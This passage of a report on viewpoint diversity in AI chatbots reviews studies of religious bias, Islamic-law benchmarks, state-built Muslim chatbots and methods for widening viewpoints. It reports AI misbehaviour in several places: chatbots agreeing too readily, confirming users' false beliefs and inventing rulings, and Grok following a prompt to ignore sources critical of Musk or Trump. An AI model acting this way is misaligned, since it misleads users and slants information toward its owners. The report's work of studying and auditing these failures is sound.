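The first two rows add up to 30.2 percent. This is the effect of religion itself, which the models have in common. Shared training text could explain it, since models trained on similar web pages would learn similar attitudes toward the Catholic Church or the Witnesses.

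The researchers add the third and fourth rows to get almost 36 percent. They argue that such large differences between models probably did not come from pretraining alone, and suppose that fine-tuning plays a crucial role. But the 14.8 percent is only a general readiness to encourage change, which favours no faith. Fine-tuning is a likely cause of that readiness because it can make models too agreeable. The 21.1 percent is more relevant to religious bias and harder to explain. Some of it could have arisen in pretraining, because providers collect different texts in different mixes of languages.

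The Grok results offer some support for the researchers' view. Of the three Grok models they tested, only Grok 4.20 differed greatly from the other chatbots. If all three Grok models were trained on similar text, something else must explain the difference, and fine-tuning is the obvious candidate. A proper test would compare an open model before and after fine-tuning, which this study did not do. The study also provides no evidence that xAI or anyone else wanted a chatbot to favour Catholics.

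Some unequal treatment may be justified. Jehovah's Witnesses shun many people who leave, and a friend who knew this would probably mention it to someone about to join. Judaism traditionally doesn't seek converts, so a rabbi might also urge caution. The researchers accept that "not all asymmetries necessarily indicate bias", but they don't try to identify which are justified.

One way to sort these answers is to ask whether a model applies the same consideration to every group, and to leaving as well as joining. Shunning is a reason to think twice before joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, but it also makes leaving more painful, and the models encouraged people to leave. They were therefore judging the group as well as warning about the consequences of membership. Many people would agree with that judgement. Grok's remark about grace is harder to defend, because no fact about Catholicism or Buddhism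 explains why an attraction to one might come from God and an attraction to the other might be tourism.

The researchers work at Brigham Young University, which the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints owns, and at the B. H. Roberts Foundation. The foundation and the Simmons Research Endowment funded the study. The researchers' own church is among the 14 affiliations, but it was not one of the groups that the models most clearly favoured or disfavoured. The human raters came from the research group and knew that the study was about bias. The scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro also call for caution, because GPT-5.4 rated its answers 0.8 points more encouraging than the human raters did.

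People rarely ask for thoughts on conversion without giving any other detail. When the researchers varied the wording in a smaller test with three models and four affiliations, the scores changed but the relative positions of the groups stayed much the same. But all the questions were in English, and the results might differ in a country where another religion is dominant.

Studies in other settings have found that models favour other religions. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), which is about religion in AI financial advice, summarises several of them. One found that models often put Islam in negative contexts and Hinduism in positive ones. Another found too many Hindus in stories about life events in India. In a third, a model simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew, and the Christian won most often, whether the prompts were in Arabic, English or Russian.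 Changing the language of a prompt therefore doesn't always change which view a model favours, although it did when the subject was a national government.

### Would a believer recognise the answer?

A chatbot can mention a faith politely and still get it wrong. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) uses the term "tradition-flattening" for answers that blur the differences within Christianity, for example by answering a Catholic's question as if the user were an evangelical Protestant. In one scenario, a user's Baptist grandmother and Catholic boyfriend disagree about whether his baptism as a baby was real. A good answer would explain each position in terms its supporters accept, rather than just say that all Christians value baptism, which is true but doesn't help the user.

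Chao's benchmark has 120 scenarios, most of them sorted by how much Chao expects Christians to agree. Core beliefs such as the Trinity come first, followed by disputes between churches, such as infant baptism, and then minor questions on which believers are free to differ. A separate group covers personal crises such as abuse or grief. Each of 14 models answered without special instructions and under three sets of instructions. A panel of three LLM judges scored the answers from 0 to 100.

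| Instructions | Average score | Core beliefs | Disputes between churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| General guidance on religious questions | 91.1 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Guidance plus the user's tradition | 90.9 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| The same, plus a request to compare views | 89.0 | 84.8 | 90.9 |

Asking for a comparison of views lowered the scores, most of all on core beliefs. In these comparisons, models more often presented a central doctrine as just one opinion and made more false claims about sources. A longer list of viewpoints can evidently make an answer worse when users want to know what their own church teaches. But if someone outside the church wonders whether the Trinity is true, the answer should include other religions' views. The right range of views depends on which question the user is asking, and a short message may not make that clear.

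The gain from general guidance is probably smaller than it appears. Chao wrote both the instructions and the scoring rules, so the instructions partly revealed what the judges would reward. Chao also had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers, including a Southern Baptist and an Eastern Orthodox Christian. These reviewers gave lower scores than the judges in 92 percent of comparisons, and they were harsher on answers written with instructions than on those written without them. A rough correction for this difference cuts the gain for general guidance from 4 points to about 1.5 and turns the small gain for comparing views into a loss of about 4 points.

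Simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for real ones, because a model that misunderstands Orthodox Christianity would play an Orthodox reviewer badly. The ranking of beliefs is also Protestant, as Chao acknowledges. For example, it places ordination among secondary matters, while Catholics and Orthodox Christians consider ordination essential to a church. Chao adjusts the scoring rules for questions from those traditions but keeps the ranking.

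### Four right answers in Islamic law

Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and each regards the others as legitimate. A question about how to pray can therefore have four correct answers. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) uses 800 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, each with one correct answer from each school, to test which school a model follows when the user doesn't name one. A model with no preference would pick each school's answer about 25 percent of the time.

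Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that. GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali answer 35.6 percent of the time, and models built for Arabic speakers picked the Hanafi answer 32 to 33 percent of the time. The researchers report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference was statistically significant after correcting for testing 26 models. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since 35.6 percent of 800 answers would be far too large a share to be chance. The researchers may have based the significance tests on fewer answers.

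The researchers suggest that the Arabic models' preference for the Hanafi school comes from text written in the Gulf. That explanation is doubtful because the official school in Saudi Arabia and Qatar is the Hanbali. The multiple-choice format also forces the models to state a preference, as the political quizzes did.

If a chatbot favours one school of Islamic law without saying so, a Moroccan who follows the Maliki school might adopt a Hanbali ruling without realising that their own school disagrees. Naming the school in the question doesn't always prevent this, because models sometimes gave another school's ruling anyway.

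*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that chatbots' written answers often attributed a view to "scholars" without naming a scholar or school, and merged several opinions into one. When asked whether Islam permits music, for instance, the chatbots often summarised more than one opinion without saying who held which. Such an answer might score well for covering different views, but a believer couldn't use it to find out what their own school teaches.

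The best model scored 93.8 percent on the benchmark's other 9,213 questions, which cover the Quran, the sayings of the Prophet and Islamic law. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that includes three Shia schools and asks models to explain legal reasoning instead of recognising a correct option. The best of nine models got 67.65 percent right and made things up in 21.25 percent of cases. Six of the nine accepted false claims in a question more than 40 percent of the time, so they would often have confirmed a user's mistaken idea of a ruling.

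Accuracy can also vary between languages and schools of Islamic law. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o got 46 percent of its answers right in English and 28 percent in Arabic. It scored 56 percent on Hanafi law and 37 percent on Maliki law. They think the reason may be that a few websites supply much of the training text on Islamic law. A gap between schools can arise this way without anyone having favoured the Hanafi school.

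### Chatbots built for Muslim users

Some governments and companies have responded by building their own products. Qatar's communications ministry sponsored Fanar, an Arabic chatbot platform, to provide what *Fanar* (2025) describes as "sovereign AI". The platform sends religious questions to a separate system that searches Islamic sources before it answers. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version with different components for quoting scripture, giving guidance with citations, and calculating inheritances or obligatory alms.

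Saudi Arabia's equivalent is HUMAIN Chat, which launched in August 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the state's investment arm chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, owns the company behind it. In its announcement, HUMAIN (2025) called the chatbot's model "Fluent in Islamic Culture, Values and Heritage". More than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model to fit Islamic values, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. The model builds on earlier ones from a Saudi government authority.

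These products don't seem to know more about Islam than their American rivals. In Abdelaal and colleagues' test, Fanar-Sadiq scored 81.6 percent, above the ordinary Fanar model's 66.0 but below ten general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A small version of the Saudi model scored 59.5 percent, but the researchers did not test the much larger version that HUMAIN Chat uses. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) found that ChatGPT was more accurate and better at citing sources than Fanar and Ansari AI, an assistant made for Muslims. In one example, only one of Fanar's two references to the Quran was accurate.

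The better argument for such products is that they offer a different default. A Muslim who asks how to deal with guilt might reasonably want an answer that begins with repentance, without having to explain their religion first. People in Riyadh who can use both ChatGPT and HUMAIN Chat have more choice than before, much as Gab's Arya gives American conservatives another option.

But a state that builds a chatbot also decides which version of Islam the chatbot presents. HUMAIN chose the evaluators, and "Islamic values" could mean the views of the official clergy, of the Shia minority in eastern Saudi Arabia, or of Muslims who disagree with both. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that relying on a single source of religious rulings could create a "legal monoculture" that erases the diversity of Islamic law. A chatbot from one religious authority could have this effect even if all its rulings were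 correct.

This describes what the owners could do, but there is no good public evidence yet on how HUMAIN Chat handles disagreements among Muslims or whether it would criticise the crown prince. Researchers could begin by giving it Abdelaal and colleagues' 800 questions, then asking them again without the answer options to see whether it mentions that other schools disagree.

A church or mosque can offer its own chatbot without a government's budget by writing a system prompt for a commercial model. In Chao's test, telling models the user's tradition raised their score for respecting the user's preferences from 91.8 to 93.6. The congregation would choose the chatbot's starting point, but the provider could still replace the model or change its safety rules without asking. Even a state may remain partly dependent on an outside provider, since one of Fanar's two main models started out as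 Google's Gemma 2.

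## Ways to widen the range of views

A chatbot may omit viewpoints on assisted dying because of its training text, its fine-tuning, its owner's instructions or its notes on the user. No single remedy deals with all of these causes. Providers can retrain a model or change its rules, users and rival developers can set it up differently, and outsiders can test it. Most of these remedies leave the original provider with some control.

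### Rewarding a model for coverage

Providers already train chatbots on rewards, so they could reward them for covering a range of views. Yu Fu, Seongho Son and Ilija Bogunovic tried this in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They started with a collection of everyday situations, each with a list of perspectives that a language model had written and people had checked. About half the lists repeated an idea, for example by giving the same objection about property rights as both a legal and a moral point. After removing duplicates and adding to the shorter lists, they had 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each.

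The model first learned from 16,000 sample answers to list several perspectives and then summarise them in ordinary prose. It then practised on 12,000 situations, and each answer earned a reward:

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + distinctness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

A small program calculates coverage by pairing each perspective in the answer with at most one on the reference list. Suppose the list for assisted dying has five perspectives and the model gives four different ones, three of which match. Covering three-fifths of the list earns 1.2, and full marks for distinctness and format bring the total to 1.7. If the model adds a fifth perspective that only rewords one of the others, the distinctness reward drops from 0.3 to 0.1. But a fifth perspective that nobody holds doesn't lower the reward, because the reward doesn't include validity, the share of an answer's views that people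 support.

The distinctness reward limits padding. When the researchers removed it, the answers kept getting longer during training. When they gave it the same weight as coverage, the coverage score fell by about a fifth.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the much larger GPT-5.4. The researchers' own test estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how fully an answer expresses the listed perspectives. The last column gives OvertonScores, which range from 0 to 1.

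| Model | Method | Researchers' own test | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary request | 21.0 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | Request for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on the reward | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | Request for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped the small model, but GPT-5.4 with only a prompt scored slightly higher on OvertonBench's questions, which were unlike the small model's training data. An LLM judge produced these OvertonScores, counting a person as represented if the answer contained one clear perspective that matched theirs. Human participants applied a stricter standard, so the judge's scores aren't comparable with theirs.

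The prompts probably exaggerated how much training helped on the researchers' own test. The ordinary request limited the model to a single paragraph. The request for several perspectives suggested angles such as "historical" and "technical", which are not positions that people hold. A better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

Training the model took eight high-end chips, which any large provider could afford. Users would have more to read, although the researchers describe the trained models' answers as concise. The smaller trained models' summaries averaged 314 to 349 tokens, excluding the list of perspectives before the summary, while some prompted models averaged more than 800. The provider would also keep full control, because it would choose the reference list. Fu and colleagues warn that their own list may favour the values of majority groups.

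### Combining models from different communities

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes an earlier method that leaves the main model unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a small open model on news and social media posts from the left, centre and right. Each copy comments on the user's question, and the main model combines the comments into one answer. If the user asks for a particular viewpoint, the main model uses only the comment that best fits it. To match public opinion, the main model answers once for each comment, and the system averages the results, weighted by each community's share of the population.

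The method raised coverage by 68.5 percent on average in the original tests, but it did badly on health questions. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) compared it with a simple instruction to reflect diverse values. The instruction produced higher coverage than the method in the fine-tuned versions of all eight models. With ChatGPT as the main model, coverage was 32.2 percent with the instruction, 26.7 percent with no special instruction and 18.1 percent with the community models. On a question about donating one's only kidney, the answer with the instruction mentioned cultural and religious beliefs, while the combined answer mostly recommended seeking medical advice. Community models trained on political news may have little to add on such a subject.

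The method lets an outside group add a model for a community that the provider has neglected, without access to the main model's parameters. But the provider's main model still writes the final answer and could play down a community model's comment. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no weighting can recover the views of a community that has no model in the system.

They also note that the effect of equal weighting depends on how the designer divides up opinion. With one model each for the left, centre and right, each gets a third of the weight. If the designer splits the left into two models, its share rises to half, even though people's opinions haven't changed. Running seven models for every question also costs more than running one.

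### Asking for several answers

Prompting takes fewer resources than either method, and users can do it themselves. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, researchers told four commercial models to brainstorm climate change solutions as different from each other as possible, then give a final answer. The final answers became a little more varied and recommended renewable energy less automatically. But they still rarely mentioned alternative economic systems, and they mentioned clean transport less often than before.

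The researchers scored only the final answers, so a user who also read the brainstorm might have found more ideas. A model can often list options it would almost never choose. Someone who wants a range of views should therefore ask for the whole list instead of letting the model pick from it.

Users have to know to ask for several viewpoints, though. A provider could add that request to its system prompt, which would help all its users at once, but it could remove the request just as easily.

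### Rules from the public

Providers that train models on written rules could let the public help write them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate such rules more easily than the private choices of paid raters. The best evidence on whether public rules change answers comes from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an experiment with Anthropic's models. A sample of Americans submitted 275 statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on them. A program then sorted the voters into two groups, of 708 and 386 people, according to how they had voted. Each statement received a score:

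group-aware consensus = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

A statement that 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. A statement that everyone in the larger group but no one in the smaller agreed with would score 0, even with 65 percent support overall. This scoring keeps the larger group from outvoting the smaller, but it also removes the rules the groups disagree on most.

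The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and an otherwise identical model on rules written by Anthropic. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and the model trained on them showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other declined to answer.

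On political survey questions, however, the model with public rules was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. The public's rules reduced distributional pluralism, but the experiment didn't measure how many viewpoints each answer covered.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model that applied OpenAI's existing rules. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

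After an internal review that considered risks such as large-scale manipulation, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It did not check the final proposals with participants or report whether the new rules changed ChatGPT's answers. In February 2025, OpenAI had said that its models were following the rules better mostly because of improved training and only partly because the rules had changed, so new wording alone may have little effect.

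Meta held a forum with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta's report, *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, says the results shaped the design of its products, but includes no measurements of the chatbot's answers to support this.

Looking for consensus makes sense for rules about politeness or honesty, but less so for contested topics. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each rule in a chatbot's constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreements. A chatbot could then learn that people disagree about assisted dying without the rules choosing a side. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council" to give the public a role. Both are still proposals, and a provider could ignore a council's advice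 unless a law or contract made it binding.

### Settings and personas

OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting different values. A user could then choose a Catholic or a secular setting, for example, but the provider would still decide which settings to offer and what each one meant.

A setting can also produce a caricature. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether it brings the model closer to the real group:

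improvement = distance from the group before − distance from the group after

Suppose 30 percent of a country's Catholics support legalising assisted dying. Of the chatbot's answers, 60 percent favour legalisation by default and 5 percent do with the Catholic setting. The setting moves the answers by 55 points, but their distance from the views of real Catholics falls only from 30 points to 25. A user would see that the setting had a strong effect and might wrongly assume it was accurate.

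An accurate setting can still narrow what a person sees. Someone who chooses the Catholic setting for questions about prayer may forget that it also affects answers about elections. A chatbot's memory can have the same effect. Wu and Bodhwani point out that predicting one user's preferences well doesn't mean a system represents the disagreements among people.

If a chatbot shows several viewpoints at once, users don't have to know in advance that those viewpoints exist. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes chatbots with several personas that answer the same question side by side. On assisted dying, for example, a religious objector and a supporter of patient choice could each state their case.

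One underlying model usually generates all the personas, though, and they may also share its memory. If that model knows little about why disability campaigners object to assisted dying, a persona that speaks for them will probably argue their case badly. Even eight separate models left gaps in OvertonBench, and one model generating eight personas might well leave more.

There is little evidence yet on how people would use such a product. Most research on pluralistic AI relies on automatic scores or expert judgements, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* calls for studies with real users. It also cites research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily. So many users might turn off the personas they dislike, especially if reading several answers takes longer.

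### Models that others can retrain

When a company releases a model's parameters, other people can run their own copies and change the fine-tuning. The company can't alter those copies by editing its system prompt. Peter argues that newer methods make this fine-tuning affordable for many communities because they train only a small number of parameters. A group of doctors could offer a chatbot that explains vaccines, for instance, or a government could offer one with checked information about voting.

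*Narrowing the Horizon* offers some evidence that specialised models can preserve more variety. ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about the climate, gave a mix of solutions closer to the pretrained models' mix than the commercial chatbots did. Like the chatbots, though, it treated alternative economic systems differently from the pretrained models. The researchers conclude that pluralism requires specialised models, but one model on one subject isn't enough to establish that.

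Even after retraining, the original provider's choice of pretraining text still shapes the answers. Peter also expects that companies may make their models harder to retrain as their control over them improves. A provider can stop releasing new versions too, which would leave communities with an increasingly outdated model.

Chatbots run by a government or a community often still depend on a leading firm's model, as Qatar's Fanar does on Google's Gemma 2. Beltoft and colleagues warn that a national model without its own deliberate rules may default to the norms of the leading providers. If it has its own rules, much of the control passes to the authority behind it rather than to its users.

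### What outsiders could check

Journalists and researchers can make slant in a chatbot's answers harder to hide, even though they can't change the answers themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's published rules as a public reference point for criticism. But to find out why a chatbot broke a rule, outsiders need to know how the company built and instructed it.

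The table shows what three kinds of outside scrutiny could reveal about each of four cases. The first three are real, and the last is hypothetical.

| Case | Published prompts with a log of edits | Disclosure of training text | Repeated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In February 2025, Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | The line itself and the date it appeared | Nothing | A change in the answers, if the questions covered it |
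| In July 2025, Grok changed its answer on the greatest threat to Western civilisation overnight | Whether a new instruction came first | Probably nothing | The date of the change and whether it was consistent |
| Chatbots answer more favourably about China's government in Chinese | Probably nothing | How much state-coordinated text the models learned from | The gap between languages, but not its cause |
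| A provider recruits raters who favour one party | Nothing | Nothing, unless it includes the ratings | A shift, if auditors test the model before and after |

Publishing a prompt costs a company almost nothing, although it can help people get around the chatbot's safeguards. It doesn't prevent mistakes, since xAI had already started publishing Grok's prompts when the chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025. Published prompts also may not show everything. In the 2026 election test, researchers found hidden text in their requests to Grok.

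If companies disclosed their training text, researchers could measure its contents directly instead of searching for memorised phrases. Companies would find this harder to accept, since it could reveal trade secrets or help publishers sue them. To prove what caused a slant, researchers would still have to train models with and without the text in question, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2.

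Audits can detect a slant whatever its cause, but they need many answers. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about assisted dying 100 times a week and it usually supports legalisation in about 60 of its answers. By the usual statistical standard, the share supporting it would have to change by about 14 percentage points from one week to the next before the auditor could rule out chance. With 1,000 answers a week, a change of about 4 points would be enough.

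Testing more questions creates more false alarms. By the same standard, an auditor who tracks 100 unrelated questions should expect about five apparent changes a week even if nothing has happened, and would need to repeat the test before accusing anyone. The auditor can tell when a sudden change happened only if they were already asking the right question beforehand. Keeping some questions secret would stop the provider from training its chatbot to pass the test.

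An audit can also miss errors that cancel out. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of equal size choose the same option. A model that reverses the two figures is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group but still matches the overall figure of 50 percent. Audits that use blank accounts would also miss any slant that comes from a chatbot's memory of a user.

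Some groundwork for regular testing exists. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people in many countries about AI, planned to start in 2026 to survey the same people repeatedly, according to its *Democracy and AI*. It also runs Weval, a system for testing models. Repeated surveys could help auditors tell whether a growing gap between a chatbot's answers and public opinion comes from a change in the chatbot or in the public.

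### Who decides which views to include

A wider range of views isn't always better. *Narrowing the Horizon* warns that training a model for as much variety as possible could bring back the toxic views that fine-tuning had removed. The paper favors keeping valuable ideas, but acknowledges that someone has to decide which ideas are valuable.

The reward that Fu and colleagues used also risks false balance, because it treats every perspective on the reference list as worth including. A provider that used the reward only for contested topics would still have to decide which topics are contested.

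Publishing the list of viewpoints and the reasons for leaving others out would make these decisions easier to challenge. Disability campaigners, for example, could ask the provider to add their objection to assisted dying if it was missing. An independent body could maintain the list, though it would then hold some of the power the provider has now. If every provider used the same list, one omission could affect all their products.

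### Leaving diversity to competition

That risk is one of the best arguments for leaving diversity to competition. Rival companies can disagree about which views are reasonable, and one company's mistake need not spread to the others. Users who dislike a chatbot's slant can leave, and no official has to approve a list of opinions. Competition also lets some products give short, direct answers while others set out every side.

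Competition between chatbots can widen the range of views only as far as the products differ, and most mainstream chatbots lean the same way on American politics. Competition also rewards what users notice and like, and they may like a chatbot that agrees with them. A company that added an unwelcome but reasonable viewpoint could lose customers to one that left it out. Users are also unlikely to switch because of a missing viewpoint if they don't know it is missing.

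Competition would work better if users had better information, with or without government rules. If regular audits reported which viewpoints each chatbot tends to omit, users could choose a product that covers them or ask their current chatbot for those views by name.
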